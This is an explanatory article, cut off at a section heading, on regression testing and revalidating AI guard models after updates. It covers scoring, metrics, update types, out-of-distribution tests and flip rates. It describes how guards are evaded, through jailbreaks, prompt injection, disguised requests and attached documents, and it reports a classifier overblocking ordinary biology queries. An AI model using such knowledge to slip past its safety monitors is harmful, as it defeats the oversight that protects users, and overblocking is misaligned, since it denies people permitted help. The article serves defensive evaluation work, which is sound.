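# Regression testing and revalidation of guard models after incremental updates

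## What is a guard model, and what counts as updating one?

A guard model is a classifier that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and labels them harmful or acceptable. It is often a small language model, and it runs alongside a larger one, called the protected model. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on one open guard, guard models have become a common safety layer because they check prompts and responses against a safety policy separately from the protected model, so a deployment need not rely on that model alone for safety.

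Developers update guards often, and each update can break something that worked before. Regression testing checks for this by running a fixed set of cases on each new version. Revalidation is broader and involves regathering some or all of the evidence that originally justified trusting the guard. How much of each an update needs depends on how the guard reaches its verdicts and which part of that process the update changes.

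A guard can filter the protected model's inputs or outputs, and many deployments filter both. Input filtering stops a harmful prompt before the protected model answers. Output filtering checks the answer, which gives the protected model a chance to handle a harmful prompt safely. NVIDIA reports on its page for Meta's Llama Guard 4 that, in some internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did but also increased refusals more.

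### From a prompt to a verdict

Shieldstral is a convenient example because its workings are public. The French company Mistral released it with open weights on August 4, 2026, and describes its design in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). The model has about three billion parameters and treats moderation as a yes-or-no question.

Every request follows a prompt template, a fixed frame with slots for the parts that vary. A system message, always the same, restricts the answer to "yes" or "no". Three fields follow: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a query that asks one question ("Does this content promote physical violence?"), and the document to judge. The instruction and the query together are the policy text. The network processes the whole thing in a single pass and produces a logit, a raw score, for each word or word fragment that could come next. The software keeps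 two of these, for "yes" and "no", and discards the rest. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the formula that turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, and a wide gap pushes the score towards 1 or 0, depending on which logit is larger. Finally, the guard flags anything that scores above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

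Mistral's tutorial *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* includes both easy and borderline cases. Under the query about physical violence, a question about exercises for core strength scores 0.003, and "How can I hurt someone without being caught?" scores 0.986. In a borderline case, the guard screens prompts for a children's educational platform, and a user asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The request scores 0.531, a logit gap of only about 0.12. The guard flags it at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 but not at 0.7. Even a small change to the network could change the decision in a case like this one.

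The score depends on the policy text as much as on the document. The same tutorial runs one abusive, vaguely menacing message through three queries, and it scores 0.007 for hate speech, 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats. Older guards use categories fixed during training. Llama Guard 3 learned 14 hazard categories and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" plus the category, and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* explains that the probability of the first word serves as the score. To give such a guard a new category, its developer normally has to retrain it. A team using Shieldstral can instead edit a sentence in the policy, though Ponak cautions in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that it is still an open question how faithfully such models follow the supplied policy rather than what they learned in training.

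### Recall, false positive rate, precision and F1

Suppose a team runs a guard on 1,000 test cases, 100 of them harmful.

| | Guard blocks | Guard lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guard catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly blocks, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were harmful, here 90 of 135, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.67 × 0.90 / (0.67 + 0.90) = 0.77. Lowering the threshold can only add blocks, so recall and the false positive rate both rise or stay level.

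Precision and F1 also depend on how much of the test set is harmful, so comparing them across test sets can mislead. For English responses, Meta reports a recall of 0.931, a false positive rate of 0.040 and a precision of 0.947, which together imply that a little over 40% of the test cases were harmful. If 1% of live traffic were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 19%.

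### What training changes in the network

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained network, the billions of numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. For each labelled example, the training software measures how little probability the network gave to the right answer, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeated over many examples, this can develop an ability the network barely had. On a test of fine-grained policies, the general model Shieldstral is built on never predicted a violation, so its recall was zero. Fine-tuning on public safety data raised recall to 46%, and a training set that also included generated examples raised it to 95%. Because every input passes through the same weights, an adjustment made for one kind of case can change the verdict on any other.

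LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by training far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the network computes with W + BA. If W has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, it holds about 9.4 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 98,000, roughly 1% as many. Calvi and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found no significant difference, with F1 of 87.1% against 87.8% on one validation set and 84.4% against 83.9% on another. Removing B and A restores the old guard exactly. While they are in place, the network applies W + BA to every input, so the guard's behaviour can change on any input even though W is fixed.

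Retraining from a base model sets aside the old guard's weights and fine-tunes a general language model, usually on the old training data plus whatever has accumulated since. The base may be the same as before or new. Llama Guard 4 kept the product name but had a new base. Meta started with Llama 4 Scout, a model that routes each piece of text through some of many parallel sub-networks called experts. Meta removed all the routed experts, kept the single shared one, and trained what remained on a blend that included the training data from two Llama Guard 3 models.

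### The ways a deployed guard changes

An incremental update here means any change to a deployed guard short of building a new one. The table lists five kinds, in rough order of how much of the guard they alter, followed by a switch to a new base model, which is at best a borderline case.

| Change | What differs | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The cut-off | Every score |
| Policy text | The words around the document | All weights |
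| Compression | The precision of the stored weights | The training behind them |
| Small fine-tune | Existing weights, or added LoRA matrices | The starting point, which is the deployed guard |
| Retraining with added data | All the weights that training reaches | The base model and most of the data |
| New base model | The whole network | Perhaps the name, the policy and the data |

A new threshold is the only one of these changes whose effect can be fully predicted from stored scores. Editing the policy text leaves the network untouched but can still change verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had general-purpose models judge records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, then reworded the policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent in meaning. The rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond what rerunning an identical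 prompt would flip. Moving an exception to the front of the policy had the largest effect in three of the four small models, while a frontier-scale model showed no excess flips. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), rewording the moderation instruction cut the false-alarm rate of Llama-3.1-8B, an older general-purpose model, from 97% to 49% on one benchmark, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 21% to 24%. None of these models was a dedicated guard. Mistral trained Shieldstral, which is one, on many paraphrases of each instruction. That should make it less sensitive to wording, but a team that edits its policy still has good reason to check.

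Compression stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a guard fits on cheaper hardware. The rounding is small, and so is its average effect, but the loss varies by language. Meta's 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3 is about 40% smaller, and its recall on responses fell from 0.931 to 0.925 in English and from 0.805 to 0.785 across other languages. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B ONNX* reports that F1 for Montevive's 4-bit version of Shieldstral fell by 0.003 in Catalan, 0.011 in English and 0.033 in Basque. With 450 prompts, the Catalan drop amounts to a case or two. Montevive's explanation is that rounding noise decides cases where the two logits were already close. The Basque loss fits this explanation, as the guard was already weak in Basque, with an F1 of 0.40.

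Adding training data can also lower a guard model's performance in one area while improving it in the intended one. Calvi and colleagues trained one version of Shieldstral on public data and another on the same data plus generated examples of fine-grained policies. The added examples raised F1 on fine-grained policies from 61.1% to 84.4%, but F1 on Aegis v2, an established safety benchmark, fell from 88.5% to 87.1%.

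### When the guard stays fixed and its surroundings move

A guard can also start failing when nobody has changed it, for example when a product begins attaching retrieved documents to its users' queries, a common technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five models acting as guards 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Verdicts on the queries flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. Verdicts on responses flipped in 8.4% of cases. Attaching a single document produced most of the effect.

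Swapping the protected model also affects an output guard, which then has to judge a different style of response. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guards' F1 scores varied markedly depending on which model had written the responses, and suggests that training a guard on a single model's responses is part of the cause. Some classifiers depend more closely on the protected model because they read its embeddings, its internal numerical representation of a text, instead of the text itself. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that the performance of such classifiers fell sharply once the embeddings had drifted by 1% to 2%, and recommends retraining them every time the protected model is updated.

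Traffic also drifts, and this is harder to notice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal, because correct labels for live traffic seldom arrive in real time. Days or weeks may pass before a periodic test finds the problem.

### Why updates keep coming

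Much of the pressure to update a guard comes from attackers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that open in a deployed guard. The first is a familiar harm in a new form, such as a dangerous request rewritten in classical Chinese. The second is a harm that is new to the guard but expressed in ordinary wording, as when a bank finds that its guard lets through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor, the company behind the paper's guard, now adapts it to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours.

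User complaints about wrong blocks also prompt updates. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set its classifiers to block almost all biology queries and send them to a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes such interventions as a major criticism among developers, some of whom were looking to rely less on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch in August, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks to the less capable model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The announcement gives no comparable figure for harmful and dual-use requests, saying only that Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on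 them.

That second check is the difficult one. A test result applies only to the version tested, meaning one set of weights at one numerical precision, with one template, policy text and threshold, in front of one protected model and one stream of traffic. Versions that share a name can behave differently, as the Llama Guard series shows. Meta's tests found that version 4 roughly matched or exceeded version 3 overall. Yet when She and colleagues attached documents to queries, version 3 was the steadiest input guard of the three Llama Guards they tested and version 4 the least steady, with 24% of its verdicts flipping. As output guards, version 4 was the steadiest and version 3 the least steady. A test of version 3 as an input guard would therefore have been a poor guide to how version 4 behaved in that role.

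A team can renew some evidence about a guard quickly, for example by rerunning a stored benchmark overnight. Evidence about out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything in the guard's training data, takes far more work to renew, because somebody has to find or invent the unfamiliar cases and label them, and a case stops being unfamiliar once it enters the training set. Different kinds of change call for different amounts of retesting, but if a guard changes every few days, the tests that justified trusting it can easily become out of date before the team repeats them.

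## Does a test on unfamiliar inputs still hold for the next version?

Developers usually test a classifier on a random share of their labelled examples that they held out of training. For a guard model, this gives little information about new attacks, because the held-out prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts and share their formatting and phrasing. In out-of-distribution (OOD) validation, the team instead holds out a whole dataset or a whole family of attacks and tests the guard on that.

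### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this choice changes the result, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. A little under half were malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), plain harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, and harmless text such as office emails. Fomin ran each prompt through a general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. He then trained a probe, here a logistic regression that predicts "malicious" or "benign" from those activations. A probe trains in minutes, which helps because leaving out each dataset in turn requires training a new one every time.

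The results are given as AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe's AUC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn. It fell to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other underlying models, and the drop in AUC across all four ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

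Results varied widely around the average, depending on the dataset and the underlying model. On a dataset named safeguard, accuracy was 97.9% when the probe had trained on other examples from the same source and 96.7% when it had not. On another, jayavibhav, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. With InjecAgent held out, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both probes had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation, so a team that switched base models and reran only that test would have had no warning of the difference.

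The gap may arise partly because the probe learns to recognise datasets. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a prompt's source reveals its label in these datasets. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was larger, at 12.5 points, on five datasets that mix both kinds. AUC barely changed when Fomin removed 14 features that looked like such shortcuts, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it.

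Fomin acknowledges limits to holding out datasets. The prompts are fixed, so the test does not measure how a guard performs against someone who keeps rewriting an attack until it gets through. If several datasets come from similar methods, holding out one leaves similar ones in the training data, and the test understates the gap.

The figure of 0.912 pools the outputs of 17 classifiers (Fomin merged two of the datasets), each trained without one source. A team would ship none of these, because it would normally train its deployed guard on all the sources. The result therefore describes a training procedure more than any particular guard. This distinction is minor for a probe, since fitting a logistic regression twice to the same data gives the same classifier, but it matters for a fine-tuned language model, which can turn out differently each time it is trained.

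### New prompts, or just harder ones?

A team can also write prompts that no guard has seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. For the nine guards in the published comparison, accuracy was between 6.5 and 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

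| Guard | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Drop in points | Share of all harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |

Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but accepts that the data cannot prove it. The new prompts could instead have been harder. The two sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts, with 135 of 145 in the new set and roughly 800 of 1,300 in the public one. A guard that lets most prompts through will therefore be less accurate on the new set even if its recall has not changed.

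That accounts for nearly all of Llama Guard 3's drop. Young's totals imply that its recall was poor on both sets. It caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, depending on how it handled the ten harmless cases. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so a gap of more than 50 points remains even when only harmful prompts are compared. The mix also makes Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B look better than it is. It has the smallest drop, but it wrongly blocks about a third of harmless prompts, and such errors barely lower a guard's score on a test set that is 93% harmful.

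The new prompts were probably harder. Most disguise a request as research, security testing or ordinary business. In one published example, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. A careful human moderator could let that through without more context. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, which is evidence against outright ambiguity, but Young also concedes that the prompts may be biased towards attack styles expected to succeed. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is ±8.2 points, which is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result but larger than Granite-Guardian's entire drop.

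Testing people on both sets can help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) cite such a check in image recognition, where researchers had rebuilt well-known test sets by following the original procedure. Classifiers lost accuracy on the rebuilt sets, while people did about equally well on both. If human moderators also found Young's two sets equally easy, difficulty would be a much weaker explanation.

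A large drop can also mean that the two tests define harm differently. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector from ProtectAI had a perfect F1 on the paper's own 50-case test and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The detector probably failed the second test because its developers trained it to spot prompt injection, meaning instructions planted to hijack a model, while JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly direct requests for something harmful. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught 0% of harmful requests. Neves and colleagues instead interpret the drop as memorisation.

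The difficulty of the prompts is less of a concern when comparing two versions of one guard, because both are tested on the same prompts. But those prompts have to stay out of both versions' training data.

### Same training data, different guard

Suppose a guard catches 70% of the attacks in a held-out family, and the team then retrains it with a few hundred new examples. The 70% may change even if the guard's score on familiar prompts does not. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the main theoretical reason. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on familiar data. For example, if every harmful prompt in a training set also happened to be long, a network could learn to detect harm, length, or some blend of the two. These solutions would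 score the same on the ordinary test but differently on short harmful prompts. Which one the network learns can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary details such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the training examples.

In their text experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They took five copies of BERT whose original training differed only in the random seed and fine-tuned each one 20 times with different seeds, which gave 100 models. All 100 had accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4% on familiar sentence pairs.

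They then ran the models on "stress tests", sets of unfamiliar pairs that each probe one weakness. Some pairs contained spelling errors or meaningless additions such as "and true is true". Another set, HANS, contained pairs on which shortcuts fail, such as assuming that sentences sharing most of their words imply each other. The models differed much more on these tests, and their accuracy on familiar pairs did little to predict which would do well. The rank correlation between familiar accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Across the other tests it ranged from -0.07 to 0.43. Doing well on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of doing well on another. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress-test result applies to the individual trained model, and that supporting a claim about a training method requires testing models trained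 from several seeds.

They replicated and extended an earlier experiment from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which also fine-tuned BERT 100 times. Accuracy on familiar inputs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. One type of unfamiliar pair swaps subject and object, and the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

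Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) later formally defined underspecification in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Their definition uses the largest group of models that all have low error on the training and validation data but disagree with one another on nearly all unfamiliar inputs. The degree of underspecification is this group's share of all the models that a given architecture could become. The definition does not tie performance on familiar inputs to performance on unfamiliar ones, and Teney and colleagues conclude that a team cannot use accuracy on familiar inputs to pick the best model for unfamiliar ones without some further assumption.

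Some of the measured variation between seeds comes from the finite test set rather than from real differences between the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates the two sources by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, of which only 0.21 would have remained on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, 2.08 of 2.24 points would have remained. These were familiar inputs, and test-set noise of that size could not produce McCoy and colleagues' 66-point range, but it could easily account for a difference of a point or two between versions of a guard.

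These studies predate current guards, but newer work has found the same thing in them. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained guards with about 400 million parameters on 29,095 prompts from Aegis v2, running most set-ups with 15 seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.4 to 2.0 points for accuracy on familiar prompts, but 8.8 to 19.6 points for the share of prompts wrongly flagged on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Even at the low end of the OR-Bench range, two guards trained the same way with different seeds would differ by roughly ten points on average. Retraining can therefore change the false positive rate on unfamiliar prompts substantially, even when the team has changed nothing on purpose.

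This effect is milder in chat models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned the same model on the same data with five random seeds and scored how harmful its answers were. In the most extreme case, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, though some of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers.

Test results are more likely to carry over to the next version if a team keeps the same base model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 base models the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They then recorded how often each of the resulting 150 chat models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models built on the same base, compared with 0.811 when the bases came from separate training runs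 on the same data. The same attack template, out of 91, was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base and 27% of pairs that did not.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Alderete and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. A correlation compares the pattern of weak spots and ignores a rise or fall that affects all prompts alike. When Chang and colleagues looked at how often models broke overall, the safety-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance between models. So an update that keeps the base model may well leave a guard weak against the same kinds of attack while changing how often they succeed. That is an extrapolation from billion-parameter chat models whose safety training differed only in the order of the examples.

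Real updates usually change the data too. Neves and colleagues had to drop several sources from their guard's training set after a licence audit, and its F1 fell by about 0.16. Training longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.02. A later section covers six production updates to another guard, including its scores on threats it had not yet been trained on.

A good result on one unfamiliar test set is also weak evidence about a different one. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models on natural language inference and measured accuracy on seven unfamiliar test sets during training. Scores on such sets tend to rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove that effect, they predicted each score from the model's accuracy on familiar inputs, then checked whether a model that beat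 its prediction on one unfamiliar set also beat it on another. The relation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and could differ between models even for the same two test sets. A team that wants to know whether an update has damaged performance on unfamiliar inputs therefore needs to test on several unfamiliar sets.

### When familiar accuracy is a useful guide

The first reason for optimism is a study by Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar images, but on many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line. Across 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a later rebuilt version of it, accuracy on the original explained 99.5% of the variation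 in accuracy on the rebuilt version. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line and seldom off it.

If guards behaved this way, revalidation would take much less work, because a team could fit the line once and then estimate each new version's OOD accuracy from its score on familiar prompts. Alderete and colleagues report averages that give this idea some support. The table lists four of their trained guards, each averaged over 15 seeds, and a general-purpose eight-billion-parameter model that had instructions but no guard training. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless ones allowed.

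| Model | Familiar prompts (Aegis v2) | Adversarial prompts (WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 80.8% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 27.1% |
| General 8B model, instructions only | 76.8% | 77.7% | 2.6% |

Among the trained guards, those with higher accuracy on familiar inputs also do better on both unfamiliar sets. The general model is an exception, with the lowest familiar accuracy and by far the best results on unfamiliar inputs. Any line relating familiar to unfamiliar results would therefore hold only within a family of similarly trained guards. Even there it would describe averages, while a team ships a single run, and single runs varied widely on OR-Bench.

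Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose unfamiliar cases come from a different hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar images scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different line. The type of shift also mattered. When the researchers added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the line explained 44% of the variation, but it explained 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

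Adversarial inputs are a likely exception for a reason that a small mathematical model in the same paper makes clear. Imagine two classes of points in a space with d dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin, with random noise of width σ around each centre. A linear classifier separates them. A shift then multiplies the distance of the centres from the origin by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and pushes the centres a distance β in a random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

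|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The left side is the distance from a perfect line. The right side shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in a space with very many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one direction the classifier relies on, and a perpendicular push does no damage.

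Suppose a classifier with 84% accuracy works in 100,000 dimensions, and its inputs are shifted, without rescaling, by half the standard deviation of the noise. If the direction of the shift is random, accuracy changes by no more than about 0.1 points with 95% probability. An adversary who knows the classifier can aim a shift of the same length along the direction it relies on, which lowers accuracy to 69%. The proof requires the shift to be independent of the classifier, and someone who probes a guard until a prompt gets through violates that condition by design. This is a toy model, and guards are not linear classifiers of Gaussian noise, but independence is plausible for a change of topic or user base and implausible for a jailbreak.

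A new version may do better on a stored file of old attacks without being any harder to attack, because those prompts are in the file because they beat an earlier model. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest how large this effect might be. They took the tenth of the prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on others. The prompts broke models sharing the first model's base almost as often, but broke models from a separate training run on the same data about 7% less often, although nobody had tried to make those models safer.

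Fine-tuning can raise accuracy on familiar inputs while lowering it on unfamiliar (OOD) ones. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared retraining all the weights of a pretrained image network with training only its last layer, called the head, which turns the network's features into an answer. Averaged over ten datasets, retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy on familiar inputs and 59% on OOD inputs, compared with 83% and 66% for training only the head.

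Kumar and colleagues trace the effect to the new head, which starts with random values. Its early errors send large corrections back into the layers below. In the simplified linear network they analyse, each correction to those layers is a combination of the training inputs, so the features of familiar inputs change while those of inputs pointing in new directions stay the same. The head is then fitted to the changed features and works poorly on the unchanged ones. They found this effect when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. With weaker features or a small shift, full fine-tuning could do better on unfamiliar images too. Training the head first and then the whole network gave better results than training only the head or fine-tuning everything from the start.

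It is unclear how far this carries over to guards. The risk should be greatest when a team puts a randomly initialized classification head on a new base model. A small fine-tune of a deployed guard starts from a head that already works, and guards such as Shieldstral reuse the language model's own output layer instead of adding a head. Alderete and colleagues compared decoders of both kinds, and the ones without a new head did about as badly on adversarial prompts, at 55.7% and 57.7%. Distortion by a random head therefore does not seem to be the main reason these guards handled unfamiliar prompts poorly. An update can still raise the score on familiar inputs while lowering it on unfamiliar ones. An average over familiar inputs can also hide negative flips, which the next section covers.

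### What an OOD claim has to state

A claim like "Our guard catches 80% of new attacks" is of little use six months and ten updates later, because nobody can tell which guard was tested, on which attacks or under what settings. A reusable claim must include six pieces of information.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact weights, including their numerical precision |
| Threshold | The cut-off, and the data used to choose it |
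| Template | The full prompt frame and policy text |
| Test distribution | Where the prompts came from, what counted as harmful, what share was harmful, and what the guard's training data had in common with them |
| Date | When the prompts were collected, and when the test ran |
| Interval | The uncertainty, and the kind of variation it covers |

The threshold needs recording because one that suits familiar prompts may not suit others. Neves and colleagues tested the GuardNet ensemble on 50 cases, which they disclose may have overlapped with public attack patterns, and found an F1 of 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. On JailbreakBench the best threshold was 0.80, F1 was only 0.71, and the guard wrongly blocked 53% of the harmless prompts. AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how well a deployed guard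 performs at the threshold it uses.

Changing the template affects accuracy much more for some guards than for others. Young tested five guards with seven templates each. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by no more than one percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A team that does not know how sensitive its guard is to the template should treat a new template as a change that could invalidate old results.

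Even an officially separate test set needs to be checked for overlap with the training data. Alderete and colleagues audited the public release of Aegis v2 and found that 219 of its 1,964 test prompts also appeared in the training set, 34 of them with a different label. They removed the duplicates before scoring. About a third of the forum prompts they used as an additional unfamiliar test were also in the training data. Prompts written after the training data was final cannot have leaked into it, though they may closely resemble older ones. If the test prompts are old, attackers have also had time to change their methods.

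Fomin reports an AUC of 0.912 with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915, which is very narrow because the test had 105,034 prompts. The interval reflects random variation in which prompts were drawn from the 17 sources, but not variation between those sources and new ones. At a fixed threshold, accuracy on individual held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. To forecast performance on a new kind of attack, a team would do better to treat each dataset as one observation and accept a much wider interval. Claims about a training recipe also have to allow for differences between seeds, though this doesn't apply to claims about one shipped version, since its weights are fixed.

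A usable claim might read: "Guard 4.2, with 8-bit weights, template 7 and a threshold of 0.5, blocked 164 of 200 harmful prompts, or 82%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 87% for prompts of this kind. Contractors wrote the prompts in October 2026 as role-play jailbreaks under policy 3. We ran the test on November 2. The training data contained neither these prompts nor any other role-play jailbreaks." A matching claim would give the false positive rate on harmless role-play.

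When version 4.3 arrives, the team can compare its description with this one item by item. If only the threshold has changed, the stored scores are enough to recalculate the result. If the weights have changed, the 82% is only a forecast for version 4.3, and the team has to run the 200 prompts again to measure its actual rate. If version 4.3 has also trained on role-play jailbreaks, the team needs a family of attacks that the model has not seen.

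## How can a better average hide newly broken cases?

Suppose the team runs the same 200 role-play prompts on version 4.3, and it blocks 168 of them, four more than version 4.2 did. The new version may have blocked four prompts that 4.2 missed and still blocked everything 4.2 did, or it may have blocked 24 that 4.2 missed and let through 20 that 4.2 blocked. The total is the same either way, so the team has to compare the two versions prompt by prompt.

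### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) as a share of all test cases:

NFR = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

The positive flip rate (PFR) has the same denominator. If B is the share of cases that both versions get right, the old version's accuracy is B + NFR and the new version's is B + PFR. Subtracting one from the other gives

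old accuracy − new accuracy = NFR − PFR

The change in accuracy equals the share of cases an update fixes minus the share it breaks, so it doesn't show how large either share is. If the old version gets 9,200 of 10,000 test cases right, and an update fixes 400 cases and breaks 300, accuracy rises from 92% to 93% despite the 300 newly broken cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
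|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,900 | 300 | 9,200 |
| Old version wrong | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 92% to 93%, yet 3.0% of all cases are newly wrong, and they make up 300 of the new version's 700 errors. Accuracy would also have risen to 93% if the update had fixed 100 cases and broken none, or if it had fixed all 800 old errors and broken 700 other cases. From the two accuracies alone, a team could tell only that the NFR is between 0% and 7%.

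Some papers divide instead by the cases the old version got right, which gives 300 / 9,200, or 3.3%. The choice makes little difference for an accurate classifier but a large one for a weak classifier. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the smaller denominator and reports a flip rate of 29.3% when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The old model got only 1,245 of 3,000 questions right, and 365 of those flipped, so the rate over all questions was 12.2%. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, which implies about 430 positive flips.

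### Why a guard needs two rates

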